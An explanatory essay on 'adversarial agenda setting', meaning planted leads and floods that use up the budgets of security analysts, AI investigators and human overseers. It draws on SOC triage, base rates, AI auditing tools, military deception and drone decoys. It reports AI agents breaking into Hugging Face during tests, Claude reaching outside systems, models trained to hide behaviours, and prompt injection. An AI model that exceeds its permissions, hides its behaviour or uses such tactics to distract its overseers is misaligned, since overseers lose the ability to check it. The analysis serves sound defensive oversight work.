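# Adversarial agenda setting: how planted leads distract AI investigators and human overseers

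## How investigators choose what to examine

Adversarial agenda setting is the practice of influencing what an investigator examines in order to draw effort away from what matters. It usually works through planted leads, which are pieces of information that an adversary creates or promotes so that somebody will use up time checking them. The investigator does not have to believe anything false about the main question. If they use up their time, money or computing on something else, the main question goes unanswered. The method is much older than computers. It matters for AI oversight because AI agents now do a good deal of the checking of computer networks and other AI models, and a small number of people read their reports.

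Whether the method works depends on how an investigation runs when nobody is interfering with it.

### From event to verdict

An investigation starts from events, such as a login or the copying of a file on a company's network, or a single conversation in a test of an AI model. Most events attract no attention, but some produce a lead, which is information that gives an investigator a reason to look further. A lead may be a tip-off from a colleague or a warning from a detector, a program that compares events with a list of suspicious patterns or flags whatever is unusual for a given user.

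Detectors produce leads in bulk. Security staff call them alerts, and large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC) to handle them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, attribute part of the volume to rules that engineers tune for broad coverage, which fire repeatedly on common patterns. Often a rule matches correctly but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, which an analyst can learn only by checking the local context. To build a test, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and sampled 1,247 alerts. An attack accounted for 225 of them. The other 1,022 were innocent, and 433 of those recorded only a successful login to a mail server.

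Triage is the quick first sorting that decides which leads get a full investigation. In a security operations centre, the first tier of staff either closes an alert or escalates it to more senior colleagues. Escalating a false alarm wastes those colleagues' attention, but wrongly closing an alert can let an attack continue, because a closed alert may get no further review.

Investigators can also miss evidence before triage, when they choose which records to examine. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems. There were too many to read and the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. It announced three incidents on July 30. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator,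 staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Once triage has confirmed an attack, security teams begin a full investigation to establish what happened. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) list the questions these teams commonly ask: how the intruder arranged to keep access, which other machines the intruder reached, and what data the intruder took. The effort needed to answer such questions varies enormously and is hard to guess from the lead. Among the attacks the researchers staged in their laboratory, one lasting three minutes produced nearly 1.8 million lines of raw log, while another lasting two minutes produced 58.

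The last step is the verdict, which goes to the overseer, the person or body that decides what to investigate and acts on the findings. A false positive is a lead that passes triage even though nothing is wrong. Usually, only the full investigation reveals that nothing is wrong.

### The investigators of 2026

An AI investigator is an AI agent that gathers evidence and reports on a system, a model or an incident. Security operations centres already run them on live alerts. One of them, *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), had processed 53,849 alerts by July 2026 at an internet company with billions of users. SherAgent takes over after filters have thinned out the raw alerts, and it works backwards from a single alert through the logs. At each step it writes a database query for the process, file or connection that came just before. It discards results that look irrelevant, then adds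 up to three that seem worth following to a tree that records the state of the inquiry. It stops when it has found where the attack got in or has no branches left to try. In one case, the alert was about a program that had contacted a malicious address, and SherAgent traced the program back through a renamed file and an archive to the original download.

Other agents investigate AI models. In these cases the audited party (the organisation, person or AI model under investigation) is a model that may have habits its developers neither intended nor noticed. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this work. A researcher writes short descriptions of situations to try, and an auditor agent acts them out with the target model over many turns, playing the users and inventing the results of any software tools the target calls. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits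 such as deception or flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts. The process is the same as in network security, except that conversations take the place of events and the judge's scores take the place of triage. Developers have since made automated audits part of how they assess a new model before publishing their findings on it. Anthropic included one in its assessment of Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model.

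*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI investigator on cases where the right answer is known. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or a habit of deferring to the user, and trained the models not to confess when asked. The investigator questions a model, records observations and hypotheses in a research log, and keeps a running list of behaviours it suspects. It has a set number of turns, so pursuing one suspicion leaves fewer turns for the others. When the turns run out, it must cut the list to at most ten candidates, and a separate model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

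In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners at 17 organisations, including analysts who assess alerts, engineers who maintain detectors and managers responsible for the results. Most were glad to give language models repetitive work such as drafting reports, but a majority did not want to give them the central judgements about whether an attack was under way and what it had done. Conventional security work suffers from false positives, but these practitioners feared that staff who rely on a model's output would overlook the real attacks it misses.

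What AI investigators do is a separate question from how well they do it, whether or not someone is trying to mislead them.

### Why the budget binds at the full investigation

The investigation budget is the total time, compute, money or reviewer attention available for checking leads. Detection and triage don't usually exhaust it, because a detector can look at every event and triage takes little time per lead. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports that analysts in security centres who are overwhelmed by alerts can often investigate only a limited number of them.

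In their account of SherAgent's deployment, Li and colleagues report that the centre they studied received thousands of raw alerts a day, and that hundreds still needed manual investigation after filtering and the removal of duplicates. (Both figures are about ten times higher in their abstract.) A person needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. Staff checked ten of the agent's cases a day and 980 in all, which implies 98 days of operation and about 550 alerts a day. Without the agent, investigating that many alerts would take about 90 to 180 hours of human work a day, or roughly 11 to 23 people working on them full-time in eight-hour shifts.

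The agent needs less than four minutes and less than ten cents per alert, so an overseer can afford to have it investigate all 550. The limit is now how many of those investigations staff can check. They checked ten cases a day, about 2% of the total, and the centre accepts the agent's findings on the rest without review.

In a harder case, even the computing becomes expensive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigated how the agents had behaved. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They received roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them picked out by a simple text search, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Other AI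 agents read the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computing, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only a small number of extracts by hand. They acknowledged that they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents, and that the work would have been impossible in the time without them.

Interviewees in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, cited by Thurner and colleagues, did not see false positives as a primary issue. They complained more about managers whose measures of success did not fit the analysts' work. Most other studies that Thurner and colleagues review do list false positives among the causes of overload, and Anand and colleagues connect them with slow repairs and missed attacks. The disagreement is about how much harm the wasted checking does, since it follows from arithmetic that there is a great deal of it.

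### Base rates

The base rate is the share of all events that are violations. When it is low, most leads are false even if triage is quite accurate.

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 events, 10 of which are violations. Triage passes on 90% of the violations and 9% of the innocent events as leads, and drops the rest.

| | Events | Passed on as leads | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 9 | 1 |
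| Innocent events | 990 | 89 | 901 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | 902 |

Only 9 of the 98 leads are real, so about nine leads in ten are false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from evidence to its probable cause, gives the same answer:

P(violation | lead) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

People tend to overestimate how many flagged events are violations. When they hear that triage catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 9% of innocent events, they conclude that a flagged event is probably a violation. This is the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores that innocent events outnumber violations by 99 to 1. Better detection hardly helps, since catching all ten violations instead of nine would only raise the share of real leads from 9 in 98 to 10 in 99. Halving the rate at which triage flags innocent events helps more, since it leaves about 54 leads of which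 9 are real, or one in six.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the argument into computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Its machines write a million audit records a day. An intrusion touches about ten records, so Axelsson treated the day as 100,000 events of ten records each, and assumed that two of them were intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one innocent event in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 innocent events, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do.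 Axelsson said these inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds under large changes to them as long as intrusions stay rare.

The 2000 journal version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pays more attention to the officer, who might learn to ignore the alarms long before there were too many to check. Suppose instead that the staff in the 1,000-event example never tire, that they investigate every lead the budget allows, and that a full investigation always reaches the right verdict. The overseer can pay for 100 investigations, which is enough to cover all 98 leads and find 9 of the 10 violations. Triage dropped the tenth, so spending more on investigations would not have found it. Displacement, meaning the real cases left unexamined because the budget went to other leads, is zero.

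This arrangement is wasteful but workable, even though 89 investigations find no violation. The figures are averages, and chance alone will move the number of leads by about nine in either direction, so a few leads from a heavy batch may have to wait for the next. But nobody chose the 89 innocent events. They happened to resemble violations, as innocent events do at about the same rate in every batch. The overseer allowed for that rate of accidental false leads when setting the budget at 100 investigations.

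## What counts as adversarial agenda setting

An adversary can push the number of leads past that budget by deliberately adding more. Suppose the adversary arranges 102 more innocent events that look just like the ones that already pass triage. The overseer now has 200 leads but can still investigate only 100. Because the overseer can't tell the leads apart, investigating half of them will uncover 4.5 violations on average instead of 9. Displacement has risen from zero to 4.5, even though every verdict is correct.

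### The definition

Adversarial agenda setting succeeds when four conditions hold together:

- The investigator's budget is too small to cover every lead that passes triage.
- The planted lead deserves investigation on its face. A competent investigator who applied the usual standards to what is visible at triage would choose to look into it.
- Somebody gains from the effort spent on the lead, whatever the investigator concludes about it, and created or promoted it for that reason.
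- A real violation goes unexamined, or gets a thinner examination than it would have had without the lead.

If an investigator has time to examine every real lead as well as the planted one, the adversary's attempt has failed, because the planted lead displaced nothing. Displacement is also the hardest condition to prove, because it depends on what the investigator would otherwise have done. Outsiders can seldom establish that except in an experiment with a control group.

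### Where the term comes from

The phrase "agenda setting" comes from research on the press. McCombs and Shaw (1972) argued in *The agenda-setting function of mass media* that readers learn how important an issue is from how much coverage it gets and where that coverage appears. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had similarly written in 1963 that the press is much better at telling people what to think about than at telling them what to think. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs lists cues such as a large headline or the opening slot in a television bulletin. A severity score on a security alert gives an analyst the same kind of cue.

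None of this requires a plot, since an editor who leads with a story usually thinks it matters. Research on political power looks at people who shape the agenda deliberately, in their own interest. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised fellow political scientists for measuring power by who got their way in public decisions. They argued that powerful groups can also confine politics to safe issues, so that a threatening one never comes up for decision. Anyone who studies only the decisions will miss this. *Relative Power*, a University of Utah reading list on the subject, uses the term agenda setting for this idea and defines it to include both placing issues on the agenda and keeping them off. A planted lead does both, because it keeps one matter off an investigator's agenda by putting another on it.

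The closest existing term is "audit management", from accounting research. *Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a client's strategic use of diversions to make auditors less likely to discover that the client has manipulated its reported profits.

### Concealment, persuasion, noise and hijacking

Suppose an inspector has one day at a factory that pours solvent into a river through a pipe. The managers arrange an anonymous tip about doubtful paperwork for a storage tank on the far side of the site, and the inspector spends the day on the tank. This is adversarial agenda setting, and it can work even when the pipe is in plain view and the inspector's file already contains a note about it. Burying the pipe would be concealment, which would leave the inspector without a lead.

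The managers could instead use persuasion, forging a laboratory report that shows the river is clean and leaving the inspector with a false belief about it. An inspector who spends the day on the tank has an accurate belief about the tank but no finding about the river. The inspector only had to believe that the tank was worth checking, which may well have been true. Some leads both distract and mislead. A forged letter blaming another factory upstream would take up the day and, if the inspector believed it, also supply a wrong answer.

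Ordinary noise can waste as much time as planted leads, but it doesn't adapt to the inspector. A neighbour who mistakes the smell of a bakery for chemicals complains regardless of the inspection date or the inspector's budget. An adversary can time a tip for the one day that matters, model it on whatever the inspector took seriously last year, and send more tips if the inspector hires an assistant. An overseer can use past averages to plan for noise, but they are a poor guide to an opponent who reacts to the plan.

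An AI investigator can also be hijacked, through what security researchers call prompt injection. For example, somebody hides a sentence in the factory's maintenance log that tells the AI agent to ignore the river, and the agent obeys. The remedy is to stop agents from treating text in the evidence as a command. This would not protect against the tip about the tank, because the tip contains no command and an agent that follows it up is doing its job.

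### Flooding and the absorbing lead

The 102 extra leads in the example above are a case of flooding, in which the adversary sends many leads that each take little effort to check. A single absorbing lead can do about as much harm. If one lead takes as much effort as 50 ordinary investigations, the overseer has 50 investigations left for the original 98 leads and will find about 4.6 of the 9 violations.

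Floods are easier to notice than absorbing leads because the number of leads jumps and many resemble one another. Staff can group the duplicates or shift some of the burden to the senders, as software projects have tried to do with floods of bug reports. An absorbing lead barely changes the count, and staff have good reasons to let it through triage. The effort it takes up becomes clear only later. Each check that fails to settle the matter suggests another, and investigators who give up must abandon the work they have already done. The hoax that misled the hunt for the Yorkshire Ripper was an absorbing lead, as were false leads in a CIA search for a traitor.

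Flooding an investigator with leads also takes different resources from building a single absorbing one. Flooding requires many leads, which computers can generate easily. To build an absorbing lead, the adversary has to know what the investigator fears or expects to find.

### Hard cases

A planted lead can be true. Even if the tank's paperwork really is out of order, the tip counts as adversarial agenda setting if it draws the inspector away from the river. Whether a true but trivial lead distracts people effectively is a separate question, which Luippold (2009) tested in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings* on 76 auditors with an average of four years' experience. They reviewed the accounts of an invented packaging company. Luippold had understated its staff costs by about $450,000, which let the company meet a profit forecast it would otherwise have missed.

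Some of the auditors also read a warning from management that the person responsible for long-term assets had left and that the replacement came from the factory floor with very little accounting experience. The accounts for those assets had no errors for part of this group, while the others saw two real, easily spotted errors that cancelled out and so had no effect on profit.

| What the auditors received | Found the staff-cost error | Found it, among auditors who wrongly suspected fewer than five areas |
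|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 6 of 19 | 5 of 17 |
| Warning about accounts that were clean | 5 of 21 | 1 of 15 |
| Warning about accounts with harmless errors | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| Harmless errors, no warning | 6 of 19 | 5 of 17 |

Auditors whom the warning led to real errors did best, apparently because the errors made them more suspicious of the other accounts. Those it led to clean accounts did worst, and most of the few who succeeded had listed so many suspects that the right one was likely to be among them. The groups are small. The gap between the two warned groups is statistically significant among auditors with fewer than five wrong suspicions (p = 0.02), but the evidence for it is weaker when all auditors are included (p = 0.10). The gap between auditors sent to clean accounts and auditors with no diversion is not statistically significant in either analysis.

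The auditors also worked at their own pace. Those sent to clean accounts took 62 minutes on average, compared with 35 for those with no diversion, although individual times varied widely. Luippold therefore measured whether a diversion draws attention, but not what happens when it uses up a fixed time allowance.

An investigator may also work on a lead they know is false. Suppose a regulator has a legal duty to investigate every complaint, and its staff can see at a glance that forty of them are invented. The staff still lose hours investigating them, so the case should count as adversarial agenda setting, and a lead can "deserve" investigation because of a duty as well as because it is plausible. If the staff are free to drop the complaints but continue out of habit, the adversary is responsible only for the start of the work. If they continue because they fear blame, the case falls between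 these two, since an adversary can foresee that fear and rely on it.

Suppose that one resident, convinced that an airport is breaking its rules on night flights, files 3,000 complaints in a year. The airport's regulator may have time for little else, and real violations elsewhere may go unexamined. But the resident wants the complaints upheld and gains nothing from the hours the regulator spends on them. There is no adversary, so the complaints are noise, however much time they take. It would become adversarial agenda setting if a polluting factory under the same regulator paid for the resident's campaign to keep the inspectors busy. The complaints would read the same in both cases, so the regulator could not tell the difference from the complaints alone.

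### Goldman Sachs and the crisis commission

A 2010 dispute is often described as an attempt to overwhelm investigators with documents. The US Congress had set up the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to examine the causes of the financial crisis. The commission had just over 50 staff, according to Mother Jones (2010), and was due to report on December 15.

The Commission wrote to Goldman Sachs on January 28 with a list of requests, including a spreadsheet matching customer numbers to names, and set a deadline of February 26. A-Team Insight's *US FCIC Criticises State of Goldman's Slow Production* (2010) reports that Goldman sent its first data two months after the deadline, and that the Commission called it "incomplete and inaccurate". The Commission wrote to the bank 15 times in four months. Goldman eventually delivered five terabytes of documents at once.

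The Commission announced a subpoena on June 7. Its chairman, Phil Angelides, accused Goldman of "a very deliberate effort over time to run out the clock" (Ellis, 2010, *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel*). He also complained that Goldman had supplied no index. At least six other investment banks had answered the panel's specific requests, according to Truthout's *Vowing Not to Be Chumps, Financial Inquiry Subpoenas Goldman's Records*.

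News reports put the delivery at 2.5 billion pages, but nobody had counted them. The figure assumes 500 million pages to a terabyte, according to Newsday's *Goldman floods crisis commission with documents*. That allows 2,000 bytes per page, about enough for a page of plain typing. The Commission cautioned that terabytes do not translate easily into pages, according to the trade publication WealthBriefing. Its vice chairman, Bill Thomas, spoke of "more than a billion" in Cayman Compass' *Goldman accused of hindering investigation*. If the files were scanned pages of 50,000 bytes each, five terabytes would hold 100 million pages. Each member of staff would still have had about two million pages to read in the remaining six months, so the delivery was unreadable on either estimate.

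Goldman replied that it had been, and remained, committed to providing the information. A-Team Insight, which covers financial data systems, thought the bank probably couldn't extract the right records in time, since it had little reason to provoke a regulator. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) announced the subpoena on the ground that Goldman had failed to supply documents and interviews "in a timely manner", and did not accuse the bank of a document dump.

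Relations between the Commission and Goldman soon improved. *Crisis panel makes up with Goldman* (Barr, 2010) reported on June 25 that the Commission would invite two of the bank's executives to testify. One of them, Gary Cohn, began by apologizing for "any failure on our part" and promised "roadmaps" to the documents (*Testimony from Gary D. Cohn*, Cohn, 2010). But HuffPost reported that the Commission was still waiting at those hearings for a breakdown of derivatives revenue it had requested in January. The finance chief, David Viniar, said the bank did not separate derivatives from its other business. Goldman later put the share at 25 to 35 percent of revenue, according to Reuters' *Goldman's derivatives were 25-35 percent of '09 revenue*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report.

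Five terabytes without an index do not amount to a lead, because they gave the staff no reason to open one file before another. The budget was limited, and delay would still have helped any bank with something to hide. But the staff do not seem to have been distracted, if distraction was the aim. They sent Goldman a spreadsheet of the items they needed most, and when the answer was again incomplete they turned to the subpoena. Thomas complained of having to look for a needle in a haystack, which is a good description of concealment by volume. Adversarial agenda setting would have required Goldman to point the staff towards something, such as a folder of plausible evidence against another bank.

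### The argument that it works

The case for taking planted leads seriously runs as follows:

1. An investigator's budget is finite.
2. Investigators direct their effort to the leads that appear to have most merit.
3. Apparent merit is cheaper to create than to check.
4. An adversary can therefore lower the chance that the investigator finds a real violation.

In the simplest version, all leads look alike and take the same effort to investigate. If the overseer can carry out B investigations and has N honest leads and M planted ones, the chance of examining any given honest lead is B / (N + M) when there are more leads than investigations. In the opening example, that is 100 / 200, or one half. The adversary controls M, and if planting a lead takes less effort than investigating one, an overseer who raises B to keep up will expend more effort than the adversary.

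Each premise has a serious objection. Finite budgets can still grow. OpenAI at first gave Wijk and colleagues two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, then invited them back twice for four more days and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. AI agents such as SherAgent have also made investigation much cheaper. If checking becomes cheap enough, a flood only adds to the computing bill. Mother Jones remarked as early as 2010 that technology had weakened the document dump.

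But somebody still has to be able to trust the result. Wijk and colleagues described the AI agents that did most of their reading as "often-unreliable". In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) concluded from their six-day investigation that the plan to counter AI with more AI had failed its first real test. That is a lot to conclude from one hurried investigation. Experiments in which researchers give AI investigators misleading leads, and research on how people respond to repeated false alarms, test the premise better.

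As for the second premise, investigators don't have to choose cases on apparent merit alone. They can discount a tip from someone with an interest in where they look, and they can keep a random reserve, a share of the budget for cases drawn by lot. An adversary cannot crowd out these cases. But when violations are rare, a lottery mostly picks innocent cases, so much of the reserve is spent without finding a violation. Investigators can use the mathematics of inspection to work out when the reserve is worthwhile.

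The claim about effort is the least secure of the three. A lead that survives triage may take real work to fabricate, and an investigator can check every detail that makes it convincing. One contradiction may be enough to dismiss it, and the investigator may be able to trace it to whoever made it. The effort on each side depends heavily on the type of lead. A vague accusation is very easy to make and can take weeks to rule out, whereas a forged set of accounts takes a lot of work to produce and one phone call to the bank may expose it. Military deception provides a long record of the resources that convincing decoys require. More recent evidence comes from schemes that require people who submit reports to pay a deposit or prove their claim first.

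The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the planted lead does not help the investigator. A lead might help by exposing the adversary or by prompting the overseer to enlarge the budget. In Luippold's experiment, the auditors whom management steered towards real errors were the most likely to find the error that mattered. An adversary therefore has to plant leads that use up effort without arousing suspicion. The CIA and Yorkshire investigations show how long investigators can follow such leads before they suspect anything.

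## Military doctrine on making an opponent waste effort

Armies train officers to make their opponents waste effort. According to the US Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), deception can make the enemy misallocate people, money and equipment, or waste combat power on inappropriate or late actions. It can also delay and surprise the enemy, and lead them to reveal their strengths, weaknesses and intentions.

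In this doctrine, planners create a false belief only as a means of influencing what the enemy does. They must state a deception objective, which is what the enemy commander should do or not do at a particular time and place. For example, they might want the enemy to hold its armoured reserve away from the main attack until 36 hours after the operation begins. The deception fails if the commander sends the reserve to the main attack before then, even if the commander believes the whole story.

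Most military deception aims at the enemy commander, and the enemy's intelligence staff are a "conduit" that carries false signs to the commander. A planted lead may go no further than the investigator, so it has more in common with what the Army calls deception in support of operations security. This kind of deception targets a foreign intelligence service and gives its analysts so many false or confusing signs that they struggle to work out what is real. It doesn't have to lead to any particular decision. The manual also describes making the enemy misjudge which information is relevant and so misallocate its intelligence resources, which is very close to adversarial agenda setting.

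### Raising and lowering uncertainty

An ambiguity-increasing deception gives the enemy several plausible accounts of what is coming. The Department of the Army expects this to make the enemy commander delay, fail to decide, or spread forces over places far from the real attack. It works best on commanders who are indecisive or avoid risk. An ambiguity-decreasing deception feeds a belief the commander already holds, until the commander is "especially certain and very wrong". It is suited to deceiving confident commanders who accept risk, and it is harder to plan because the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of how the enemy gathers and processes information.

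Increasing ambiguity is the more direct way to exhaust an investigator. Suppose an investigator has 100 hours and five equally plausible explanations of an incident, and needs 40 hours to confirm or rule out each one, or 200 hours in total. Dividing the time evenly gives each explanation 20 hours, which isn't enough to settle any of them. Taking them one at a time allows the investigator to settle two, with a 40% chance that the right one is among them.

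Decreasing ambiguity can use up the same 100 hours, but only if the false belief creates more work. An investigator who becomes certain of the wrong culprit on the first day may close the case with the wrong verdict and most of the hours unused. An investigator who is certain but lacks proof can use all the available time searching for it. An absorbing lead therefore tends to need enough certainty that investigators commit to it and enough doubt that they can't finish.

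### Diversions, feints and displays

A diversion draws the enemy's attention and forces away from the place where the main operation will happen. The KGB operation that fed false leads to the CIA's search for a traitor was a diversion in this sense. Armies create diversions in several ways, which require very different amounts of resources. In a feint, troops make a real attack to mislead the enemy about where or when the main attack will come. A demonstration is a show of force without contact with the enemy. A display is a static imitation of a unit, equipment or an activity, such as a row of dummy tanks.

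The equivalent of a feint in an investigation would be a real but minor violation, committed so that investigators will find it. Because the violation is real, checking cannot expose it as a fake. A forged log entry is more like a display, which takes less effort to make but doesn't hold up under close inspection. Until then, it only has to look real to whatever sensors the enemy is using. The Department of the Army requires decoys, which are imitations meant to draw effort away from real targets, to look realistic to the enemy's sensors. By the same reasoning, a planted lead has to match only the features that investigators look at during triage.

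According to the manual, deception plans often take resources that a commander could otherwise use directly against the enemy. After an operation, staff should ask which real missions they could not carry out because the deception had taken the resources, and whether the benefits justified the loss. A method may also be worthless once the enemy has seen it. The British controlled all the known German agents in Britain during the Second World War, but held off using them for a major deception until the Normandy invasion. At least for sophisticated leads, these drawbacks count against the premise that making a lead look promising takes fewer resources than checking it.

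### The maxims and their evidence

The manual includes deception maxims, or rules of thumb, that the Army took from *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1980 study. The best known is Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to keep someone in an existing belief than to change it. During the American Civil War, General John Magruder had to slow General George McClellan's advance on Richmond. McClellan already overestimated the force he faced, and Magruder encouraged that belief. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies learned from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler expected an invasion near Calais, so they gave him more reasons to expect it. An adversary who follows this principle will build a planted lead around something the investigator already suspects, which is easy to guess from past cases and published priorities.

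Conditioning by repetition instead teaches an opponent to ignore real warnings. On February 12, 1942, three large German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while German jamming blinded British radar. The jamming would normally have been a warning, but the Germans had jammed the radar at the same time every day, and the operators had come to blame the atmosphere for the interference. In the year before the 1973 war, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times without attacking. The Department of the Army adds that a single source repeatedly gave Israel dates for the outbreak of war, that those dates passed without an attack, and that nobody believed the source when the date was right.

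Neither case quite fits the definition of adversarial agenda setting. The British operators missed the ships because they had stopped treating interference as a lead, not because they were busy with other leads. Repeated false alarms can therefore help an adversary even when the investigator has plenty of time, by making the investigator less willing to respond. If the investigator responds fully to each alarm until patience runs out, the alarms can both waste time and reduce that willingness.

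According to Jones' dilemma, named after the British scientific intelligence expert Reginald Victor Jones, each extra channel through which the target gets information makes deception harder, because it may reveal the real situation. But if the deceiver controls several channels, the target will find their agreement more convincing. *Deception Maxims* predates the internet, and channels have since multiplied. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports that the wide availability of video, audio and data has changed how the US military thinks about deception. An investigator should count only the channels that the adversary could not have influenced, and should give five reports that repeat one tip no more weight than the tip itself.

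According to another maxim, people trust evidence they had to work for and distrust evidence that comes easily. In the Army's account, the most successful deceptions exploit the target's own scepticism by making the target obtain the evidence or work out what it means, though the target will miss clues that are too subtle. Trusting hard-won evidence is reasonable only while genuine evidence is more likely than planted evidence to be hard to find. Once adversaries know about this habit, they can make a planted lead hard enough to find that it seems credible, and the difficulty of finding it is no longer a reason to trust it.

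Deceivers should also use as little falsehood as they can, so that most of the details the target checks turn out to be true. This makes checking a suspicious lead detail by detail a weaker defence, because several details may be true even if the one claim that matters is false. Investigators have more of an advantage with feedback, which a deceiver needs in order to decide whether to continue, change or stop the deception. The Allies learned from decoded German messages that German troops were staying in Norway, as the deception plan intended. An investigator who keeps lines of inquiry private makes it harder for an adversary to learn which leads are using up time.

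The Army says that the maxims draw on game theory, history, social science and decision theory, but its manual mostly supports each with a single story. Five of its seven historical cases come from the Second World War. Such stories are a poor guide to how often a method works, because historians write about deceptions that changed a battle and later came to light, and have little to write about when the enemy never noticed the ruse. A larger collection of cases would have the same bias unless it also included the failures. Some maxims can also explain any outcome. The success of a deception through many channels can be credited to the channels agreeing, and its failure can be blamed on there being too many to control. The cases do show that each method can work against competent opponents with a great deal at stake, but they don't establish success rates that an overseer could use in planning.

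### The price of a decoy

Russia's air campaign against Ukraine provides numbers that the older cases lack. Its main long-range weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes when it hits its target, and Russia sends cheaper decoys along with it. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports 54,538 launches of Shaheds and decoys in 2025, of which Ukraine stopped 47,275, or 87%. Decoys made up about 41% of launches between September and December. Officials published no breakdown for the earlier months, so Anokhin assumed the same share. In Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, a Ukrainian spokesman also put the share at about 40%. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35 to 40% for large attacks in 2026.

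Anokhin believes the decoys are mainly meant to distract and exhaust the air defences, although they also carry out reconnaissance. Because some carry explosives, a crew cannot safely ignore a drone even when it recognises it as a decoy, much as a regulator with a legal duty to check every complaint cannot ignore the invented ones.

Whether a decoy is worth launching depends partly on what the defender uses against it. Published estimates of unit costs vary widely, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a decoy costs $10,000, a small interceptor drone $3,000 and a large air-defence missile $4 million. A defender who destroys the decoy with one missile spends 400 times what the decoy cost. If interceptor drones hit half the time, the defender needs two on average and spends $6,000, which is less than the cost of the decoy. In general, a defender whose interceptors cost c and hit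 with probability p spends an average of c / p on each decoy destroyed. At a hit rate of one half, the defender in this example breaks even if each interceptor costs $5,000. Jamming, which Ukraine also uses, can be cheaper still.

A defender can also run out of interceptors or crews long before it runs out of money. Suppose a defender can engage 400 drones in a night and stops 90% of those it engages. If 300 strike drones come alone, the defender engages them all and 30 get through. If 353 decoys come with them and the defender can't tell the two apart, it engages only about 61% of the strike drones, and about 135 get through. If the defender could engage all 653 drones, only 30 strike drones would get through.

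Russia launched that mixture on the night of December 5, 2025. By Anokhin's count, Ukraine stopped all but 60 of the 653 drones, so its capacity must have been well above 400. If decoys were overwhelming the defences, a larger share of drones should get through in larger attacks, but Anokhin found the opposite. In attacks of 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50% sometimes got through, while in some of the largest and deepest attacks only about 5% did. (Anokhin calls these drones "hits", but the figures are launches minus interceptions.) Decoys may still be useful, since the large attacks may have been easier to stop for other reasons, such as the extra time defenders have to shoot down a drone that flies deep into Ukraine.

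The decoys might also help the missiles that Russia fires in the same attacks get through. Anokhin considers this their more important purpose. The evidence for it in Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* is weak. During a large attack on June 2, 2026, Ukraine stopped 33% of the Iskander-M ballistic missiles, compared with 26% of all ballistic missiles in May. Welsch concludes that saturation attacks had so far achieved no more than smaller, scattered ones. But this compares one night with a month, and it would miss a slower effect, in which an interceptor fired at a drone one month is unavailable for a ballistic missile the next. Ukraine's stock of Patriot interceptors was shrinking at the time.

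### How the balance moved in 2026

October 2025 was a low point for Ukraine, which stopped only 80% of drones, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that works with Welsch on the monitor. By May 2026 Russia was launching about 40% more drones a month, but only 634 got through, down from 1,077 in October. Welsch credits better coordination and newly developed interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55% more interceptor sorties in March than in February. Russian launches of long-range drones fell to 5,744 in June, the lowest monthly total since February, according to the foundation.

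Russia then launched jet-powered versions of the drone, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. These were too fast for many of the interceptors that had worked in the spring. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) estimates that jet-powered versions made up about 44% of the drones in Russia's night attacks in November.

| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Source |
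|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 83% | Anokhin |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | Welsch |
| November 2026 | 6,421 (night attacks) | 82% | Owl Insight |

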